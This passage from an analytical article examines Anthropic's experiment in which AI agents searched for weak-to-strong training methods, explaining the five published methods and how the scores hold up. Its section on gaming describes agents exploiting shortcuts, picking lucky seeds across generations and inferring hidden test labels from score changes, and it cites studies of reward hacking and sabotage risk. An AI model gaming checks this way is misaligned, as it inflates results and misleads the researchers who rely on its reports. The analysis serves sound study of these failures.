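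*EurekAgent* (2026), which describes another system for research with a measurable score, takes a similar approach, focusing on the agents' surroundings instead of a detailed procedure. Its system has more structure than Anthropic's. In each round, one session proposes ideas, several sessions implement them in parallel, and the system ranks the results and passes the ranking to the next round. A thin scaffold can still include some structure, and the best amount probably changes as models improve, since an instruction that hinders Claude Opus 4.6 might have kept a weaker model on task.

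**Lists of specific ideas did worse than vague directions.** The team also had the agents work from a large pool of concrete research ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and scores improved much more slowly. The pool leaned heavily towards a few families such as self-training, the same narrowing that later appeared in the undirected team. Generating more ideas, checking them and having models debate them reduced this problem but did not remove it. Many ideas also sounded well founded but did not work. An agent with a vague direction can change its plans after the first bad result, while one with a list keeps using computing power on ideas that the result has already made doubtful.

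*MLRC-Bench* (2025) offers some support from a different setting. It gave an agent running on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4.6, ready-made ideas for machine learning research problems. Some came from another AI system and others from leading papers and the reports of successful competitors. Neither kind consistently improved the agent's results, though an agent on GPT-4o may have lacked the skill to implement them well.

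**Agents that read their own logs seemed better than evolutionary search.** Evolutionary search keeps the ideas with high scores, makes altered copies of them and repeats the process. It can protect diversity by giving extra attempts to directions that have had few, even if their scores are low. But it has no information about an idea except its score. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that fails because the gradients, which determine how far each training step changes the model, have become enormous. The run gets a negative PGR, so evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction. An agent that reads the logs can recognise the fault, adjust the settings and run the idea again, perhaps with an excellent result.

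They add that an agent's ability to diagnose failures improves with every new generation of models, while a fixed rule for selecting and altering ideas does not. This is the most speculative of the four lessons, and it rests more on reasoning than on a reported comparison. It also doesn't account for the fact that agents working by their own judgement crowded into self-training. The vague directions were a manual way to preserve unpopular ideas, which evolutionary search can do automatically.

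The team tried three ways for agents to read each other's results. The one that worked best was copying every finding into every sandbox, where the agents could look through the files themselves. The other two were a remote database that agents could search by keyword and a remote search service that accepted fuller requests.

The weakness of both remote versions was that an agent had to know what to ask for. The agents mostly sent the search service a few keywords, even when it could handle more complex requests. An agent with all the files at hand could come across a result it would never have thought to look for.

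It is less clear how much the agents gained from sharing results at all. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from one run of their August experiment, the agents' best method closed 17.1% of the distance to a perfect safety score, compared with 23.3% when they could read each other's results. But repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than this gap of about six points, so the forum's effect could be larger or close to zero. Sharing results could also speed up the convergence that the different starting points were meant to prevent, but none of these development tests measured that.

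## The training methods the agents found

Wen and colleagues published descriptions and pseudocode for five of the agents' methods, which had PGRs between 0.62 and 0.93 on chat preference. The agents looked for ways to tell which of the teacher's labels to trust without ground truth, and most of the evidence they used came from the student.

The exact order of the five scores means little. If each had a standard error of 0.07, as in the earlier example of a 20-point gap, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.78 and 0.75, but would be unlikely to explain the difference between 0.93 and 0.62.

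### Contrast-Consistent Search with an evolution strategy: 0.93

The best of the five methods builds on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which tries to identify what a language model treats as true without using labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS. Collin Burns was later a lead author of the 2023 weak-to-strong experiment.

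For each yes-or-no question, CCS runs two statements through the model, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and records the model's internal activations. A probe then turns each set of activations into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. It learns from two properties that truth should have: the two probabilities should add up to 1, because exactly one statement is true, and one of them should be close to 0. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for "yes" and "no", training minimises the average of

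(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

A probe that gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" has a loss of 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, but the second term raises the loss to 0.25. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 1.13.

The probe could also satisfy both conditions by detecting whether a statement ends in "yes" or "no". To prevent this, Burns, Ye and colleagues subtract the average activations of all "yes" statements from the activations of each one, and do the same for the "no" statements.

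Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. In another test, Burns, Ye and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. A model's activations can therefore hold more accurate information than its answers.

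CCS has known weaknesses. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method removes the most prominent difference between the statements and assumes that the next most prominent is the knowledge the researcher wants, which may not be true. CCS also does poorly on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time, a problem that Bashkansky et al. investigated in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023). On GPT-J, the only purely autoregressive model in the 2022 tests, CCS reached 61.7%, 16 points below the probe that was given the right answers. Anthropic's student, Qwen3-4B-Base, is also purely autoregressive.

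A CCS probe would therefore be a shaky judge of chat responses by itself. The agents' method uses it as a second opinion on the teacher's labels:

1. **Training the probe.** The student reads each pair of responses in both orders. The statement that the first response is better must be true in exactly one of them, so the two orders take the place of "yes" and "no". The method trains a probe on each layer of the student and keeps the one with the lowest loss.
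2. **Deciding which side is "true".** CCS sorts statements into two groups, but its loss is the same whichever group counts as true. The method picks the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most examples.
3. **Weighting the examples.** Where probe and teacher agree, the example gets the higher of their two confidences as its weight. Where they disagree, it gets the lower one multiplied by a small number. Suppose the teacher is 0.6 confident, the probe is 0.9 confident and the small number is 0.1. The weight is 0.9 if they agree and 0.06 if they don't.
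4. **A first round of training.** The student trains for one pass on the teacher's labels, with high-weight examples appearing more often and each pair appearing in both orders.
5. **Refinement without labels.** An evolution strategy adjusts the student to make its answers more confident and more consistent.
6. **Combining 16 students.** The method repeats all of this with 16 random seeds, drops the most extreme predictions for each question and averages the rest.

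The refinement needs a score that it can compute without labels. Let p be the student's probability that the first response is better, and q the same probability after the two responses swap places. The score, or fitness, is the average over examples of

(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

The first factor is 1 when swapping the order of the responses exactly reverses the student's preference. The second is 1 when the student is certain and 0 when it is undecided. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the student prefers the same response both times, and the fitness is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the student prefers whichever response comes first, so the first factor drops to 0.3 and the fitness to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. CCS places the same two requirements, consistency and confidence, on its probe, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, while this method uses them to change the student itself.

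An evolution strategy improves a model by trial and error instead of calculating how each weight should change. This one makes a small random change to some of the student's weights, then tries the opposite change, and measures the fitness of both versions on 200 unlabelled training examples. It moves the weights towards the better version, in proportion to the difference in fitness, and repeats with a new random change.

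The fitness doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A student that always chose the longer response with complete certainty would score a perfect 1, as would one that always chose the worse response. The refinement can only sharpen tendencies that the student already has after the first round of training. The teacher matters because its labels, filtered through the probe, start the student in roughly the right direction.

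At test time each student also answers in both orders, and the method averages p and 1 − q. The student with 0.9 and 0.8 ends up at 0.55, close to undecided, so a preference for the first response mostly cancels out.

This averaging and the use of 16 students would probably help with any labels, including correct ones. The ceiling in the 2023 experiment was a single model. If Anthropic's was too, some of the 0.93 comes from comparing 16 models with one. For example, if the weak teacher scores 60%, the ceiling 80% and the method 78.6%, the PGR is 0.93. If averaging 16 ceiling models raised the ceiling to 82%, the same method would have a PGR of 0.85, which is still far above the human score. Wen and colleagues report a PGR only for the complete method, so it is unclear how much each part contributes.

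### Correcting labels with Bayes' rule: 0.78

EM posterior can overturn the teacher's labels. It treats the teacher as a noisy channel that sometimes turns the true answer into a wrong label. The label, the teacher's error rate, and how likely each answer was to begin with together determine the probability that each answer is true.

Suppose the teacher has labelled response A as the better one. The calculation needs three numbers:

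- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the teacher chooses A when A really is better.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it chooses A when B is better.
- The prior is the probability that A is better before taking the teacher's label into account. It comes from the student, before any training.

Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability that A is better given the teacher's label:

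posterior = (TPR × prior) / (TPR × prior + FPR × (1 − prior))

With a true-positive rate of 0.7, a false-positive rate of 0.4 and a prior of 0.2, the probability that A is correct is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.32), or about 0.30. The teacher's label has raised the probability of A from 0.2, but B is still more likely, so the method changes the label to B. The student then trains on the probability itself, so an uncertain correction affects it less than a clear one.

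The outcome depends on how confident the student is and how reliable the teacher is. With the same teacher and an undecided student, whose prior is 0.5, the posterior is 0.64 and the label stays A. With this teacher, the label stays A whenever the prior is above about 0.36. With a better teacher, whose rates are 0.9 and 0.1, the label would stay A even at the prior of 0.2, since the posterior would be 0.69. If the two rates were equal, the teacher's label would carry no information and the posterior would equal the prior.

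The method can therefore correct a label only if the student clearly favors the opposite label. This caused difficulty when Anthropic tried EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, because the untrained base model showed only weak preferences between the responses.

To get the prior, the method prompts the untrained student to choose between A and B, using several wordings and presenting the options in both orders, so three wordings give six answers. Each answer has a margin, which is the logarithm of the probability of A minus the logarithm of the probability of B. A margin of −1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.2 for A. The student's preference is stable if the six margins are close together, but if they vary widely, it depends on the wording or the order and is less reliable.

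The teacher's error rates are harder to get, because measuring them directly would require ground-truth labels. The method lets the rates vary from example to example, depending on the teacher's confidence, the average and spread of the student's margins, and whether teacher and student agree. For any proposed rates, it calculates how likely the teacher was to choose A, which is 0.14 + 0.32 = 0.46 in the example. It then looks for the rates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.

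EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for estimating hidden quantities by alternating between two calculations. Here the student trains on the corrected labels, and its new predictions, which should be better than those it made before training, help to re-estimate the teacher's error rates. The new rates are then used to correct the labels again. After two rounds, the final student answers the test questions without the channel model.

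The method's weakness is that it estimates the teacher's errors by treating the student's predictions as the truth. If the student is biased towards long responses, the method may count the teacher's labels as errors whenever they favour short ones, and training on the "corrected" labels would strengthen the bias. EleutherAI saw a similar risk in its experiments with retraining a student on its own predictions. After enough rounds, the student might learn whichever pattern is most prominent to it, even if that pattern has nothing to do with the task. Stopping after two rounds limits the damage, but the method still relies on the student's predictions to decide what counts as an error.

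The method is also less statistically rigorous than its name suggests. Whether teacher and student agree depends on the teacher's label, so the method partly uses the label to predict the label. It can still be useful, but its posteriors are not strictly probabilities.

### Choosing, ordering and softening the labels

The other three methods are simpler. They keep the teacher's labels, or predictions based on them, and change how much the student learns from each example.

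**Overlap density (0.75)** trains the student on only half of the examples. It ranks them by four signals, most of which come from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the untrained student represents each example:

- whether a simple classifier can predict the teacher's label from the embedding, after training on other examples;
- whether the most similar examples have the same label;
- whether there are many similar examples;
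- whether the teacher is moderately confident, ideally about 89% sure.

The last signal penalises very low and very high teacher confidence, because a very uncertain teacher is often wrong and a very certain one may be relying on a shortcut. The method puts the four signals on a common scale, takes their weighted sum and keeps the top-scoring half, with equal numbers of both labels.

**MDL curriculum (0.68)** uses all the data but starts with the labels the teacher is most confident about. The student trains on the more confident half for two passes, then on everything for three passes, with training steps half as large. It has therefore already learned the basic pattern when it reaches the less confident labels. MDL stands for minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of it. The method is only inspired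 by this principle, since it relies entirely on the teacher's confidence and never measures a description length.

The 0.68 is the most surprising of the five scores. Anthropic's researchers had already tuned training on confident labels alone, and adding the remaining labels back afterwards takes only a few more lines of code. If the score holds up, they missed an easy improvement, which suggests that 0.23 was easy to beat. Repeated attempts may also have raised the score. An outside group could check this method more easily than the other four.

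**Epiplexity (0.62)** is meant to measure how much the student can learn from each example. It first replaces the teacher's labels with the student's predictions. The student trains on one half of the data and labels the other, then the reverse, so that no prediction comes from a model that has memorised the teacher's label for that example. A second training run measures how far the student's loss, the size of its error, falls between the first and last time it sees each example. The method treats a large drop as a sign of something real to learn and a drop near zero as noise.

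The 60% of examples with the largest drops keep their new labels. The method moves the others towards 0.5, which means "no opinion", and moves those with the smallest drops furthest. If the adjustment follows a square, an example at the 20th percentile moves a quarter of the way, so a label of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The student then trains on all the examples.

The name comes from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, as opposed to unpredictable noise. The paper's simplest estimate adds up how far the loss is above its final level throughout training. The agents' version compares the loss at only two points and applies the idea to single examples, where it is much less reliable. An example the student already gets right might start with a loss of 0.1 and end at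 0.05, a drop so small that the method would wrongly class the example as noise. If the student memorises a wrong label, the loss might fall from 2.0 to 0.5, which would look like valuable structure.

### What the methods have in common

All five use the teacher as a partial guide, and four of them check its labels against something in the student.

| Method | PGR | Main clue about which labels to trust | What happens to doubtful labels |
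|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with an evolution strategy | 0.93 | A probe of the student's activations | They rarely appear in training |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | The untrained student's own answers | Bayes' rule weakens or reverses them |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | The student's embeddings | The method drops them |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | The teacher's confidence | They come in later, with smaller training steps |
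| Epiplexity | 0.62 | How much the student's loss falls in training | The method moves them towards "no opinion" |

The approach makes sense because students tend to copy mistakes that follow a pattern, as the 2023 experiment showed. Catching those mistakes requires an estimate of the right answer that the student did not learn from the teacher's labels. The CCS probe and the prior in EM posterior both provide one, because they come from the student before it has trained on those labels.

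Overlap density and epiplexity lack this advantage. If the teacher always prefers longer responses, a classifier can easily predict its labels from the embeddings, similar examples will tend to have the same label, and the student's loss on the labels will fall steadily during training. Both methods would therefore rate the labels as trustworthy. The MDL curriculum has a similar problem when the teacher is confidently wrong. This may be why the two methods that use a signal independent of the teacher scored highest, though five noisy scores are too few to establish it.

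These methods also rely on the student's own judgement. They can bring out a judgement that the student can already make, but they are of little use if it can't make that judgement or if some other pattern is more prominent. Burns, Ye and colleagues noted that CCS works only if the model can evaluate whether a statement is true and does so while reading it. They had not tested CCS on models that actively deceive. A future model with a consistent but unwanted view of what people should prefer would fully satisfy the agents' fitness score. For people overseeing a more capable system, this failure is more worrying than a student copying a few bad labels.

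### How new are they?

Wen and colleagues call most of the agents' ideas intuitive and simple, but describe some, such as overlap density, as "alien". They also say that many directions they had expected to fail worked for the agents.

Overlap density is an odd choice, because Shin, Cooper and Sala had already published an idea by that name in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024). They distinguish easy patterns, which the weak teacher and the strong student can both use, from hard patterns, which only the student can use. The teacher labels an example reliably if it contains an easy pattern. If the example also contains a hard pattern, the student can learn that pattern from the reliable label and later apply it where the easy one is missing. The student should gain more when the data contains more of these overlapping examples.

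The agents' method has the same name but works differently. Shin and colleagues first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, since these probably contain only hard patterns. They then search the rest for examples whose embeddings resemble those of the low-confidence group. The agents' four signals include no such comparison. They make a reasonable filter for noisy labels, but a large cluster of purely easy examples could score well on them, and in Shin and colleagues' theory such examples teach the student nothing about hard patterns.

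The other methods also have clear precedents. CCS dates from 2022 and already averaged the answers from the two halves of each pair. The MDL curriculum extends the confident-label baseline. The term "epiplexity" was only about three months old when Anthropic published its results, and the agent may have got it from a starting suggestion. EM posterior resembles the label models used in weak supervision, which combines labels from several unreliable sources. EleutherAI had also given a Bayesian account of weak-to-strong training, in which the labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rules than for the truth, but the student starts with a stronger prior for the truth.

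Overlap density uses a simple classifier and a comparison with similar examples, and EleutherAI's unsuccessful probes had already used both. The agents' main achievement was therefore to find versions and combinations that scored well on preference data, although similar ideas had failed on other tasks. Much machine learning research by humans is the same kind of work. The least familiar step is probably using consistency between the two orders to adjust the student's weights after ordinary training.

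The agents mostly looked for better ways to use a fixed set of labels, as the set-up encouraged. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a larger model on the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning, rather than on the small model's answers. This raised Qwen3-4B from 72.5% to 77.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, although the small model scored only 51.3%. The method needs a task with checkable answers to train the small model, so it does more to save computing power than to solve the oversight problem. But it shows that people are still finding ideas of a different kind from the agents' five.

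Novelty is a poor guide to which methods are worth using. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's August experiment, describes getting more novel methods from agents by discarding their more familiar proposals. Some of the novel methods performed better, but greater novelty did not guarantee better generalization. Methods built from familiar ideas are also easier to check. Wen and colleagues could follow all of the April methods, and spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have needed to invent them.

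### The method that scored 0.97

The published material does not identify the method behind the headline result, the PGR of 0.97 that Anthropic reports. The best of the five case studies has a PGR of 0.93. Wen and colleagues mention an idea they call "our SOTA" (state of the art), which they also tried on maths and coding, but they do not name or describe it. SourcePulse's summary of the public code lists the baseline methods but no method with a PGR of 0.97.

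The accounts of the Sonnet 4 test make it harder to tell which method reached 0.97. Anthropic says it tested the agents' "most effective method" there, while Wen and colleagues name EM posterior and call it one of the top-performing ideas. EM posterior had a PGR of 0.78, which was not the best of the five. The two accounts would be consistent if a later version of EM posterior reached 0.97, but it seems more likely that Anthropic simplified the account in its announcement. A refined version of the CCS method could also have reached 0.97, since CCS was only 0.04 short.

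A difference that small could easily be luck, so the missing name hardly affects the conclusion that the agents far outscored the researchers. But it prevents outsiders from checking the headline number or telling whether the winning method was a sound idea, a combination of many small tricks or a lucky random seed. Wen and colleagues say their public release consists of the research environment, the datasets and the baselines. Another group could rebuild the five published methods from the pseudocode, but would have to guess several settings, such as how heavily to penalise disagreement with the probe or how to weight the four signals in overlap density.

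## How the agents gamed the scoring

The agents' job was to raise PGR, and they sometimes did it in ways that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. Raising a score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task is called reward hacking. Wen and colleagues describe three shortcuts in the maths and coding questions and two ways of exploiting the scoring server. The server exploits would work on any test bed, including chat preference, where the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

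### Shortcuts in the maths and coding questions

In math verification, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. According to Anthropic, it then ignored the teacher and told the student to always choose that answer. Counting answers is a sensible way to guess, but it doesn't assess the reasoning, and it fails whenever most solutions make the same mistake.

On coding, the agents worked out how to group programs by the language model that had written them, and which groups contained more correct programs. Wen and colleagues had mixed programs from different models to remove a shortcut, but some models write better code than others, so knowing which model wrote a program helps to predict whether it is correct. Suppose a strong model wrote half the programs and got 75% of them right, while a weak model wrote the other half and got 25% right. A student that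 judged all the strong model's programs correct and all the weak model's programs incorrect would be right 75% of the time, even though only half the programs are correct.

Agents on the coding test bed also wrote tests for the programs, ran them and used the results as their answers. Programmers normally check code this way, but the test bed represents work that nobody can check so easily, and a PGR obtained by running code doesn't show how to train a model on weak labels.

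The server could not detect any of these shortcuts because the agents sent it only predictions and kept the trained student in their sandboxes. Correct answers look the same whether they come from a well-trained student or a test run. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had agents submit the trained model itself, which a separate evaluator then ran.

### Why the out-of-distribution tests missed them

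Researchers often look for shortcuts by testing on data from another source, where the shortcut should stop working. This can work if the new data lacks the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three artificial data-modelling tasks with planted shortcuts, and removed the shortcuts from a hidden test set. On the task scored by accuracy, solutions that AI judges classed as reward hacking scored a median of 25 percentage points lower on the hidden set. For the other solutions, the difference was half a point. The judges could see the hidden scores, so this does not independently confirm their verdicts, but it shows how large the drop can be.

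Anthropic's agents found shortcuts on maths and coding that also raised PGR on the OOD test sets, probably because those sets contained different problems with the same kind of flaws. For example, the most common answer can still be the right one in a harder competition, and a model's programming style persists on harder problems.

This is why Wen and colleagues kept maths and coding out of the hill-climbing, in which agents repeatedly changed a method and kept what raised the score. An agent with a reliable shortcut has little reason to keep studying weak supervision, and it could have spread the shortcut to the other eight through the shared forum. Chat preference has no final answers to count and no programs to run. They considered it resistant to hacking, though it may have subtler patterns, such as a preference for longer responses.

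### Choosing lucky seeds

The agents trained with many random seeds and kept the student that scored best. A seed determines the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so changing only the seed produces a slightly different student with a slightly different score.

Suppose a method has an average PGR of 0.70, and its score varies across random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. About two-thirds of single runs will score between 0.67 and 0.73. But the best of 100 runs will score about 0.775 on average, because the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That run makes the method look about 0.075 better than it is.

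| Number of equally good runs | Average position of the best run | Overstatement of PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the mean | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 standard deviations above | 0.046 |
| 100 | 2.51 standard deviations above | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 standard deviations above | 0.097 |

A lucky seed may produce a student that really is better and would stay better on new questions, or one that happens to be right about these particular questions. The score can't distinguish the two cases, and in both, someone who retrains with a fresh seed should expect 0.70 again. Honest researchers who report their best result also introduce this upward bias, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their own August figures.

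In the most extreme case, an agent picked the student with the best seed, used it to train the next generation of students, and repeated the process. Luck can build up this way because the new students learn some of their predecessor's lucky answers. If each generation kept half of the overstatement it inherited and picking the best of 100 runs added another 0.075, the overstatement would level off at 0.15. If each generation kept all of it, ten generations would add 0.75, about as much as the agents' entire lead over the researchers. Students are unlikely to copy their predecessors that faithfully, but the loop could inflate scores far more than a single round of picking seeds.

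### A test set that became a validation set

Machine learning researchers usually choose a method using one set of data, the validation set, and measure how good it is on another, the test set. They can use the validation set as often as they like, but should use the test set as rarely as possible, ideally once. Wen and colleagues allowed unlimited scoring and admit that their test set was "essentially" a validation set.

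The agents decided which ideas to keep by looking at test scores, so over 800 hours their methods could adapt to the peculiarities of those questions, even though the agents did not have the test labels to train on. The OOD questions for chat did little to prevent this, because they were part of the score the agents were trying to raise. Prasad and colleagues list repeated queries to the same held-out data as one of three main ways that test information leaks into a model. Researchers had analysed the problem by 2015, and one attack of this kind was used to climb a public leaderboard.

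Some of Anthropic's agents went further and inferred hidden labels from changes in their score, targeting the five questions they were least sure about. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 points, doing this once adds only 0.0125 to PGR, because an agent that would otherwise guess right half the time gains about 2.5 correct answers from five known labels. Forty rounds of five questions could add up to 0.5. The labels only help on the questions they belong to, not in training a model on anything else.

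### Limits, patches and instructions

Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

This is partly because cutting the number of scored runs from 100 to 10 only reduces the overstatement from lucky seeds from 0.075 to 0.046. A limit of ten scores over 400 hours would also mean one score every 40 hours, when a training run takes less than two. The agents would lose much of the fast feedback that made the problem suitable for them.

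Fixing individual flaws did not solve the problem, since the agents found new hacks after each patch. None of the five authors had predicted the hacks before running the agents. A test designer can therefore block the known hacks and still have little idea how many others remain.

Prasad and colleagues tested a rule against shortcuts on seven agents, one of them running on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Anthropic's experiment. The rule reduced the average rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0% of runs. Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of the seven, 76.1% overall and 73.3% with the rule. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference. Most of the agents had named the shortcut or questioned their own method in the large majority of runs where they cheated, so they were not simply unaware of the problem.

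Prasad and colleagues planted a tempting shortcut in every task, so these percentages do not apply to the April experiment. Agents in other experiments also resubmitted work in the hope of a lucky score. Arcadia Impact (2026), in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, saw agents resubmit near-identical work to exploit noisy scoring, and most of the 2.4% of methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating were re-runs of an unchanged model.

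### What the gaming means for the 0.97

Anthropic says the hacks do not invalidate its results because "we detected and disqualified these entries". In the two examples in its announcement, agents counted answers on the maths task and ran programs on the coding task. Neither hack could have raised the 0.97, which came from the chat preference task, so these two do not undermine that result, whether or not the entries were disqualified.

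The hacks that matter for the 0.97 score are label extraction and seed-picking. Label extraction should be fairly easy to detect because it requires a series of nearly identical submissions. Seed-picking is harder to disqualify because there is no clear line between it and ordinary research. An agent that tries ten settings and keeps the best is doing ordinary research, but it also benefits from luck. People can throw out extreme cases, such as the loop that produced new students from lucky ones, but they can't remove every method that an agent kept partly because of luck.

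Anthropic also doesn't say how many entries it disqualified, how it found them or how many scores the agents requested in total. Nobody on the team had foreseen these hacks, so they could only disqualify the ones they recognised. The accepted entries on chat preference might still include a hack they missed.

There are reasons to think most of the improvement is real. The five published methods have mechanisms a person can follow, and none extracts labels. The one that scored 0.93 also combines 16 students trained with different seeds, so a single lucky seed would raise its score much less. If combining them worked like averaging 16 independent scores, the standard deviation from seeds would fall from 0.03 to 0.0075, and the best of 100 such ensembles would score only about 0.02 too high. Combining students doesn't correct for settings that happen to suit the test questions, because all 16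 answer the same questions.

The agents remain far ahead even after a generous allowance for ordinary luck. Adding luck with seeds to the earlier estimate for the choice of test questions gives a combined standard deviation of √(0.07² + 0.03²), or about 0.076. This raises the overstatement for the best of 100 methods only from 0.18 to 0.19. Subtracting 0.19 from 0.97 leaves 0.78, more than three times the human score. For cheating to explain the rest of the gap, an agent would have needed something like a long breeding loop or hundreds of extracted labels, and the people checking the entries would have had a good chance of noticing either.

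It is therefore safe to conclude that the agents beat the researchers' 0.23 on this test, but much less certain that they closed almost the entire gap. The true figure for the winning method could well be nearer 0.8. Anthropic could check by retraining with new seeds and scoring the method once on chat questions not used in the search. It has not reported such a test with the original pair of models.

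### Gaming a score and pursuing a hidden aim

All the hacks that Wen and colleagues describe served to raise PGR, which is what they had asked the agents to do. This suggests that the agents were gaming the score, by pursuing their assigned target in a way the designers did not intend, rather than concealing a different aim. An agent with a hidden aim might hold back its best ideas, for example, or submit a method with a flaw that it expects people to miss. This evidence can't rule out a hidden aim, since an agent that held back a good idea would not produce a suspicious score.

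In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic similarly found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own that it pursued consistently. The model was sometimes overeager and pursued users' strongly worded goals too aggressively, but Anthropic considered this behavior "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks".

METR, which independently evaluates AI models, assessed that report in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that Anthropic had found no such evidence, but was unsure whether the company could rule out that the model was hiding its goals, partly because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, though it regarded failures like this as only weak evidence of misaligned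 goals.

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a broader pattern in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On difficult tasks, the models often cheat, oversell unfinished work and play down problems. The author calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and attributes it mainly to training that rewards work for looking good when it is hard to check. He considers it a serious problem for safety research, where much of the work is hard to check, though he does not think it amounts to intentional sabotage.

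An agent can be dangerous without a hidden aim. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a model on tasks where it could cheat. In simulations, the model was willing to do severe harm to satisfy a grader, but it appeared aligned when there was no grader to satisfy.

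## Tests on other data and on Claude Sonnet 4

After seeing how the agents gamed their scores, Wen and colleagues advised testing such methods on data not used in the search. They tested two of the chat methods on maths and coding, with the same pair of Qwen models, and tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4.

### From chat to maths and coding

For the maths and coding tests, the team could retune a method's numerical settings but not add or remove parts. Anthropic describes the two methods as the agents' best on chat but does not name them. The first is presumably the one that scored 0.97.

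The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the best human-tuned baseline was about half as high. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding. Anthropic gives no figure for the coding result, but it should mean a PGR below 0, with the student less accurate than its teacher.

The 0.94 on maths is the best evidence that the search on chat data found a real improvement. An agent that had extracted the labels of chat questions, or selected lucky random seeds, would have gained nothing on maths problems. The figure may still be a little high, because the team needed ground-truth scores to retune the method and could keep the best result. On coding, a student might also have accidentally learned a shortcut, such as recognising the style of the models that write better programs. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base throughout, so neither result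 shows whether the method works with other models.

Wen and colleagues attribute the second method's failure to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are much weaker on coding than on maths.

A simplified case shows how that can do harm. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the untrained student's errors are independent of the teacher's, and the method uses the student's label whenever the two disagree. If the student is right 75% of the time, the method corrects 10 of every 15 labels it changes and spoils the other 5. If the student is right only half the time, the method corrects 6 and spoils 9. Using the student's labels this way helps only if the untrained student is more accurate than the teacher. A more careful method would replace the teacher's label only when the student is confident, but that helps only if the student's confidence is justified.

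### A gain of half a point

Wen and colleagues tested EM posterior, the method that corrects the teacher's labels with Bayes' rule, on Claude Sonnet 4. They used Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat responses. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The 0.5-point gain probably overstates the typical gain, since it came from the best of several configurations. But a gain this small is hard to detect. Suppose that on 10% of the test questions, one of the two models being compared is right and the other is wrong. With *n* questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(0.1/*n*). For 1,000 questions that is 1 point, so a measured gain of 0.5 would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.5 points to a gain of about 2.5. Reducing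 the standard error to a quarter of a point would take 16,000 questions. Wen and colleagues do not say how many questions their test had, so it is unclear how large an improvement the trial could have missed.

### Did the winning method fail?

Other accounts describe this result differently. In its announcement, Anthropic calls both the method it tried on Sonnet 4 and the one that scored 0.94 on maths the "most effective method". Clark repeated in his newsletter, under the heading "Doesn't generalize", that the most effective method had brought no significant gain on Sonnet 4. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the "winning method" had brought no significant improvement, and attributed the half-point gain to the "best method".

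The technical report does not support this summary, because EM posterior scored only 0.78 on chat. A later version of EM posterior could have been the winner, but this is unlikely because the method depends on the student's zero-shot predictions, which are poor on coding, and the winner scored twice the human baseline on coding.

EM posterior is a better match for the second method, which failed on coding for lack of a good signal from the untrained student. The match is not perfect, because Anthropic presents that method as the agents' second best, and the method based on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) scored higher than EM posterior. If EM posterior is the second method, its failure on Sonnet 4 is less surprising, because it had already failed on coding.

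The team probably never tried the winning method on Sonnet 4, so the trial is weaker evidence against the method than the common summary suggests. The method also has no published test on a commercial model.

The team may have chosen EM posterior because it takes less compute. Wen and colleagues point out that PGR does not measure some things that matter in production, such as whether a method uses hardware efficiently and fits the existing infrastructure. The CCS method needs 16 students, while EM posterior produces a single model that runs as usual.

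### Why the labels hardly changed

Wen and colleagues found that the preferences of Sonnet 4's base model were too weak for EM posterior to usefully correct the labels.

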